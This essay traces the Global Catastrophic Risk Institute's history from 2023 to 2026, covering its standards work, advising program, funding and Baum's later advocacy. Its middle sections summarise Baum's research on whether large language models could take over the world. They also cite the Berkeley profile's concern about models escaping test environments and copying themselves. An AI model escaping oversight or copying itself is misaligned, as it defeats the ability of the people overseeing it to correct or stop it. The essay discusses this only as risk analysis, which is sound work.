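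*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is Version 1.1, the profile's first update. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* credits the profile to researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and CITRIS's policy lab. Barrett's involvement is a good reason to mention the profile in a history of GCRI, but not to count it among GCRI's publications.

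### IEEE P2863 and advice to the White House

Baum did his own standards work with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. Its project P2863 is meant to produce a recommended practice for how organizations govern their AI. The planned scope includes criteria such as safety, transparency and accountability, and steps such as auditing and staff training. In IEEE's terms, a recommended practice describes what organizations should do, which is weaker than a standard with requirements.

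Baum and Owe joined the expert working group. According to GCRI, they wanted the text to deal appropriately with catastrophic risks, environmental issues and nonhumans, which Owe had written about. Most AI ethics concerns effects on people, but a company could treat its users fairly and still run computers that use enormous amounts of energy. Cihon, Schuett and Baum had raised this problem in 2021. NIST also added environmental and ecosystem harm to the examples in its second draft.

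Of the two, only Baum was still at GCRI in 2023. GCRI does not mention the project in its 2024 annual report, so it is hard to credit the institute with any effect on the text.

GCRI had also advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2022, when the office asked for comments on its plan for federal AI research. According to GCRI, a law that took effect on January 1, 2021 requires regular updates to the plan, with goals, priorities and measures of progress for government agencies. Unlike the standards work, this advice concerned research that the government itself funds.

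### Could language models take over?

Baum published two AI papers in 2024. He may have written them in 2023, but neither GCRI's publications list nor his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives their submission dates.

*Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models* appeared online in 2024 and in the April 2025 issue of the journal Risk Analysis. Baum considered whether large language models could take over the world and cause catastrophic harm, perhaps killing everyone. He compared the characteristics that earlier theorists thought an AI would need for a takeover with those observed in the models of the time.

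Those models fell well short. Baum thought that later ones might too, if deep learning, the technique behind them, has fundamental limits. But experts disagreed about those limits, and language models had already shown abilities that surprised people. He therefore recommended that governments and companies monitor new models for the relevant characteristics and prepare stronger measures in case warning signs appeared. He thought using those measures before then might be unwarranted.

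The finding about existing models covers systems from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the finding is not evidence that the models of 2026 are safe. The method is still useful because researchers can repeat the comparison with each new generation.

Even an up-to-date comparison could reassure people too much. A list of necessary characteristics could be wrong if the theory behind it is wrong. For example, people might supply the planning ability that a model lacks, or many copies of the model might divide the work. Waiting for warning signs also works only if they come early enough to act on. The Berkeley profile treats the ability to escape a test environment and copy itself as a factor in catastrophic harm. If that were the first sign anyone noticed, there might be little time left to prepare stronger measures.

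### Rigging the values that an AI follows

The other paper, *Manipulating aggregate societal values to bias AI social choice ethics*, concerns a popular proposal that an AI should follow society's values, combined by something like a vote. Baum had criticized this idea in an earlier paper because society has no single view to discover, so someone has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

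In the 2024 paper, GCRI adds that people can cheat, and compares this danger to familiar ways of manipulating elections, including vote suppression, disinformation and sham votes. As an illustration, it uses a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria, which had a larger circle for "yes" than for "no". GCRI also lists genocide, because killing people removes their votes.

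Suppose developers build an AI to follow the majority view on whether to clear a forest, and 55 out of 100 people want to keep it. A logging company could use false claims to change the minds of six of the 55, creating a majority of 51 to 49 for clearing. Or it could arrange for the survey to miss 11 of them and win by 45 to 44. Either way, the AI would clear the forest while working exactly as its designers intended.

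The most likely objection is that democracy has the same weakness, and most people still prefer it to the alternatives. Developers who do not consult society will have to choose the values themselves, and a few executives may be easier to corrupt than a whole population. This is a good reason to consult people but a poor reason to accept the result however it was produced, especially since voters can reverse a bad election at the next one, while a powerful AI acting on a rigged count might be much harder to correct.

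Designers could borrow protections from elections, such as independent checks on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Disinformation is harder to address because honest persuasion also changes people's values. An environmental group that campaigns for the forest is also trying to change the count. To exclude the logging company's influence but allow the campaigners', the designers would have to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, which is the kind of ethical judgment they had hoped to leave to society.

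## Outreach, advising and the plans for 2024

GCRI had planned to do much more public outreach in 2023, but by most counts it did less than the year before. Its list of talks, *Speaking Engagements*, has two entries for 2023, both remote talks by Baum. On February 27 he spoke to Yale Effective Altruism about strategy and careers in preventing global catastrophe. On May 22 he gave an introduction to the subject at a symposium of the group Scholars for Society.

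The same list has thirteen talks and panels for 2022. Baum's total fell from eight to two, so the departures of Owe and Fitzgerald account for less than half of the drop.

The list may be incomplete, because Live Forever Club's summary of the 2023 annual report mentions presentations on urban design and climate change, and neither title fits them.

On January 12, 2023, Baum announced a shift toward "public scholarship" in *Updates*, a log on his website. By this he meant contributing to public and policy conversations about catastrophic risk. He had done something similar as a teacher. According to his curriculum vitae, 46 students in his geography course at Pennsylvania State University published 49 opinion articles and letters to the editor in the fall of 2009.

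His articles on New York housing and the New Jersey Turnpike were the first products of the shift, and both came out before he announced it. His curriculum vitae lists no other popular article until April 2025. Sepasspour's piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that November reached a general audience, but he was an outside contributor.

The two articles also departed from the original plan, which was to explain catastrophic risks as they came into the news. Baum chose local climate policy because he knew the issues from living in the New York area. Meanwhile, large language models had made AI the catastrophic risk that policymakers were talking about, and GCRI had years of AI research to draw on. GCRI had said it was waiting for this kind of opportunity, but Baum published no popular article about AI that year.

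In August, the announcement of new US legislation, the Health Impacts of Nuclear War Act, included a quotation from Baum. His log for 2023 shows far less press coverage than in 2022, when one Miami Herald story with his comments on Ukraine ran in 28 other newspapers. These counts leave out social media, where he was posting regularly by the end of 2022.

By his own count, Baum wrote more than twice as many unpaid peer reviews for journals and publishers in 2023 as in 2022. He also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. GCRI later described 2023 as a year in which it had chosen to "reinvest in ourselves" and reconsider its direction.

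### How the advising program worked

GCRI was more active in helping newcomers. It had run the Advising and Collaboration Program every year since 2019, and Irlam paid for the 2023 round. Anyone interested in global catastrophic risk could take part by sending a short email, which GCRI (2023) described as "practically no barrier to entry". Participants could have an individual call with GCRI about their interests and careers, join a group call to meet one another, and get introductions to people who might help them.

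In its August newsletter, GCRI named five themes for the year: diversity and inclusion, AI governance, AI politics, public scholarship, and students and people early in their careers. People did not have to fit a theme to take part, and GCRI promised to include latecomers in the next round.

Between August 14 and October 10, 44 people answered the open call and another six got in touch separately. GCRI spoke to 43 of these 50. It held 44 individual calls and three group calls, and made 54 private introductions. Those who answered the open call lived in 15 countries. About half were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the others were in countries including Kenya, Vietnam, Hungary and the Philippines.

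About half of the participants wanted careers in AI governance. The others' interests included biosecurity, recovery after a global catastrophe, the law of catastrophic risk, and extremists who might try to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear war was one of the main interests in 2022, along with AI ethics and AI policy, but GCRI did not mention it when describing the 2023 group. Some of those interested in international relations may also have been interested in nuclear war.

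The group was weighted toward AI governance, although GCRI argues against concentrating on one risk at a time. GCRI had made AI governance a theme, and the jobs were probably in that field. Someone starting out in AI governance might also gain more from an adviser who knew about nuclear weapons and climate policy than from another AI specialist.

### Comparing three years

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
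|---|---|---|---|
| People who made contact | 73 | 50 | – |
| People GCRI spoke to | 54 | 43 | 23 |
| Introductions | 22 | 54 | 16 |

The number of people GCRI spoke to fell each year as its staff shrank. The jump in introductions in 2023 is harder to interpret because that year's total includes introductions between participants, which could be numerous once GCRI had all the participants on its list. GCRI counted "professional network introductions" for 2022, and introductions between participants and people in its wider networks for 2024. If both of those totals leave out introductions between participants, the 2023 figure is not comparable with either. The 2022 and 2024 totals seem more comparable with each other, and they work out to about four introductions for every ten people in 2022 and seven in 2024.

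These numbers all measure activity and can't show whether anyone found a job, did useful research or made a catastrophe less likely. Two of GCRI's four Fellows in 2022 had come through the program, one in the 2021 round and one in 2022, which is a little evidence that it led to something. A better test would be to ask participants a year later what they were doing and which introductions had mattered. Even that would overstate the effect, since people motivated enough to write to a think tank might have entered the field anyway.

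The program probably took little staff time, so helping one or two people into good careers would be enough to justify it. If each of the 44 individual calls took two hours, including preparation and follow-up emails, the total would be 88 hours, or a little over two weeks of one person's time.

### The 2023 Fellows

GCRI named two other Fellows in 2023 besides the one studying the psychology of AI governance. They worked at new catastrophic risk organizations, one in Africa and one in the Spanish-speaking world, which GCRI described as part of a broader initiative.

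Most institutions that study global catastrophic risk are in Britain and the United States, so organizations elsewhere can involve people and governments that those institutions seldom reach. ORCG, which works on these risks in the Spanish-speaking world, is one such organization. In its review of 2024, it reported a new edition of its study of Latin America and global catastrophic risks, with a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. It also reported that it had taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. ORCG named GCRI among its collaborators, along with several larger organizations.

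### The plans for 2024 and the research that followed

GCRI's priorities for 2024 were public outreach and support for a more global field, according to Live Forever Club. It intended to pursue them through research, community support and organization development. GCRI had also planned public outreach for 2023 but mostly failed to carry it out.

GCRI's outreach failed again in 2024. Baum's curriculum vitae lists no popular articles or public talks for that year, and GCRI reported results under only two headings, research and community support. Its main success was in research, with five publications, up from two in 2023.

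GCRI and Nemesys Insights led an anonymous survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from wild animals or from scientific research, and what either answer would mean for future pandemics. GCRI pointed out that the public debate had depended on whichever experts chose to speak up. A systematic survey could show what the others thought, though it could not settle where the virus came from. Science and Deutsche Welle both covered the survey, and it probably reached more people than either of Baum's talks in 2023.

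In another paper, Baum considered whether climate change counts as a global catastrophic risk. He argued that earlier studies had defined such risks too narrowly. He treated an event as a global catastrophe if its harm exceeds a certain threshold, and compared climate change with nuclear winter. Nobody knows whether warming will cause that much harm. According to GCRI's summary, Baum concluded that this uncertainty is itself a reason to classify climate change as a global catastrophic risk. That is sensible as a definition, since a risk is something that might happen. It helps much less with setting priorities, because climate change would qualify whether the chance of crossing the threshold was 1 percent or 30 percent.

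Besides the AI papers on takeover by language models and on rigging the values that an AI follows, Baum wrote a third paper with Owe, on whether diversity is valuable for its own sake. Owe had left GCRI at the end of 2022, and journals often take months to publish a paper, so some of the work behind the five publications probably dates from 2023 or earlier. GCRI may have been more productive in its quiet year than its publications that year suggest.

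GCRI made some progress on its second priority. One of the three Fellows in 2024 was working on the field of catastrophic risk in Africa and another on international peace and East Asia. The third was making connections with the insurance industry and undergraduate education. But the advising program, GCRI's main way of meeting people abroad, had shrunk to about half its size in 2023.

### A staff of one

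In late 2024 Barrett became Senior Technical Advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the US Department of Homeland Security. GCRI announced that he could not remain its director of research while in that job and had become a Senior Advisor to the institute instead. His move was a serious loss for GCRI but arguably good for its cause, since the department had just overseen the RAND assessment of global catastrophic risk.

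Baum was now the only member of the core team. He wrote in the 2024 annual report that GCRI had considered many possibilities, "including disbanding the organization". He decided to continue, though without promising success, because he still saw a need for an independent institute that worked on all the risks.

He mainly blamed himself for GCRI's small size. Much of his work in 2024 had gone into strengthening the organization, and he admitted that this included "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago". He said much of the work should become visible in 2025, but did not say what those things were.

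Money may also be part of the explanation. Baum's curriculum vitae lists GCRI's larger grants, which totaled $457,000 in 2021 and $200,000 in 2022. It lists none for 2023 and only $53,000 for 2024, from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That would have paid for less than two months at GCRI's 2022 budget. The list leaves out smaller items, and a smaller team needs less money, so the figures do not establish whether the drop in grants caused GCRI to shrink or resulted from it. Not replacing people who left would also have made GCRI smaller, even if its funders were happy with it.

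### The outreach arrives

The outreach Baum first proposed at the end of 2022 began in the spring of 2025. He published four commentary articles that April and announced a new GCRI website, gcri.org, on May 1. The first article was about how the war in Ukraine might lead to nuclear war, the subject that had drawn him toward public work three years earlier. The others were about world peace, AI risk and democratic participation.

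In October 2025 Baum started two YouTube channels, one for GCRI on the fundamentals of global catastrophic risk and one for his personal views. The first three videos were an introduction to each channel and one on whether climate change is a global catastrophic risk. By January 2026 he had added videos on housing costs, bailouts for AI companies and contrails, the trails of cloud that form behind aircraft and contribute to global warming.

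GCRI could comment quickly by publishing on its own website and channels, since it did not need to persuade an editor. But it had to find an audience itself, whereas BBC Future and the Miami Herald had provided one in 2022.

The commentary continued through 2026, when Baum wrote about Ukraine again in February and the war in Iran in March. Also in March, GCRI published a collection of expert articles on the merits of world peace and practical ways to pursue it. In August, Baum and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security published a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk through war, research, environmental damage and disaster management. GCRI could still attract collaborators, as it had for both of its 2023 papers.

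Baum (2026) thought a takeover by language models was probably not imminent, but he found the uncertainty worrying. In his April 2025 article, he had based some of his skepticism on the theory that these models are "bags of heuristics", large collections of rules of thumb with little general understanding behind them. Models have since become much more capable, so the theory now has to explain much more. He returned to the subject in April 2026, and again in July after a series of cybersecurity incidents involving AI.

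### Baum turns to citizen advocacy

Most of Baum's commentary in this period concerned American democracy. The 2024 US election and the Trump administration alarmed him, so he began reading political science, and by July 2026 he had written seven articles on democracy and catastrophic risk. One discussed research that found many Americans already consider the status quo catastrophic. This complicates outreach on future catastrophes, because people who think they are living through one may have little patience for warnings about another.

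The research also led Baum to criticize his own career. He wrote in July 2026 that experts like him usually try to give politically neutral advice directly to government officials. Baum now believed that this "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and leaves nobody organized to push back when officials make bad decisions. He wanted experts to help citizens organize, campaign for better policies and elect better politicians.

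The criticism applies to much of what GCRI did in 2023. Its work on the NIST framework and the IEEE standard consisted of specialists advising other specialists on the wording of technical documents that few members of the public would have known existed.

Baum's main historical example was the American movement for nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which he believed helped end the Cold War and might even have prevented a nuclear war. He also argued that climate campaigners failed in the 2010s while they relied on insiders and succeeded once they involved the grassroots. Both claims are hard to test, because Soviet politics changed a great deal in the 1980s for internal reasons, and climate policy depends on who wins elections and the price of clean energy as well as campaigners' tactics.

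He acknowledged that citizens can also campaign for the wrong thing, citing opposition to nuclear power, and said that experts should inform the campaigns. But an expert who joins a campaign may find it harder to tell its supporters that they are mistaken, and officials may trust that expert's technical advice less. Some work also needs specialists. A mass movement could pressure Congress to regulate AI, for example, but specialists would still have to write the tests that a dangerous model must pass.

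GCRI could do only part of what Baum proposed because it has operated as a project of a tax-exempt charity, and US law bars such charities from campaigning for or against candidates. It can publish research on political organizing and explain the risks to people who want to organize, but other people, or Baum in his own time, would have to do the work of helping to elect better politicians.
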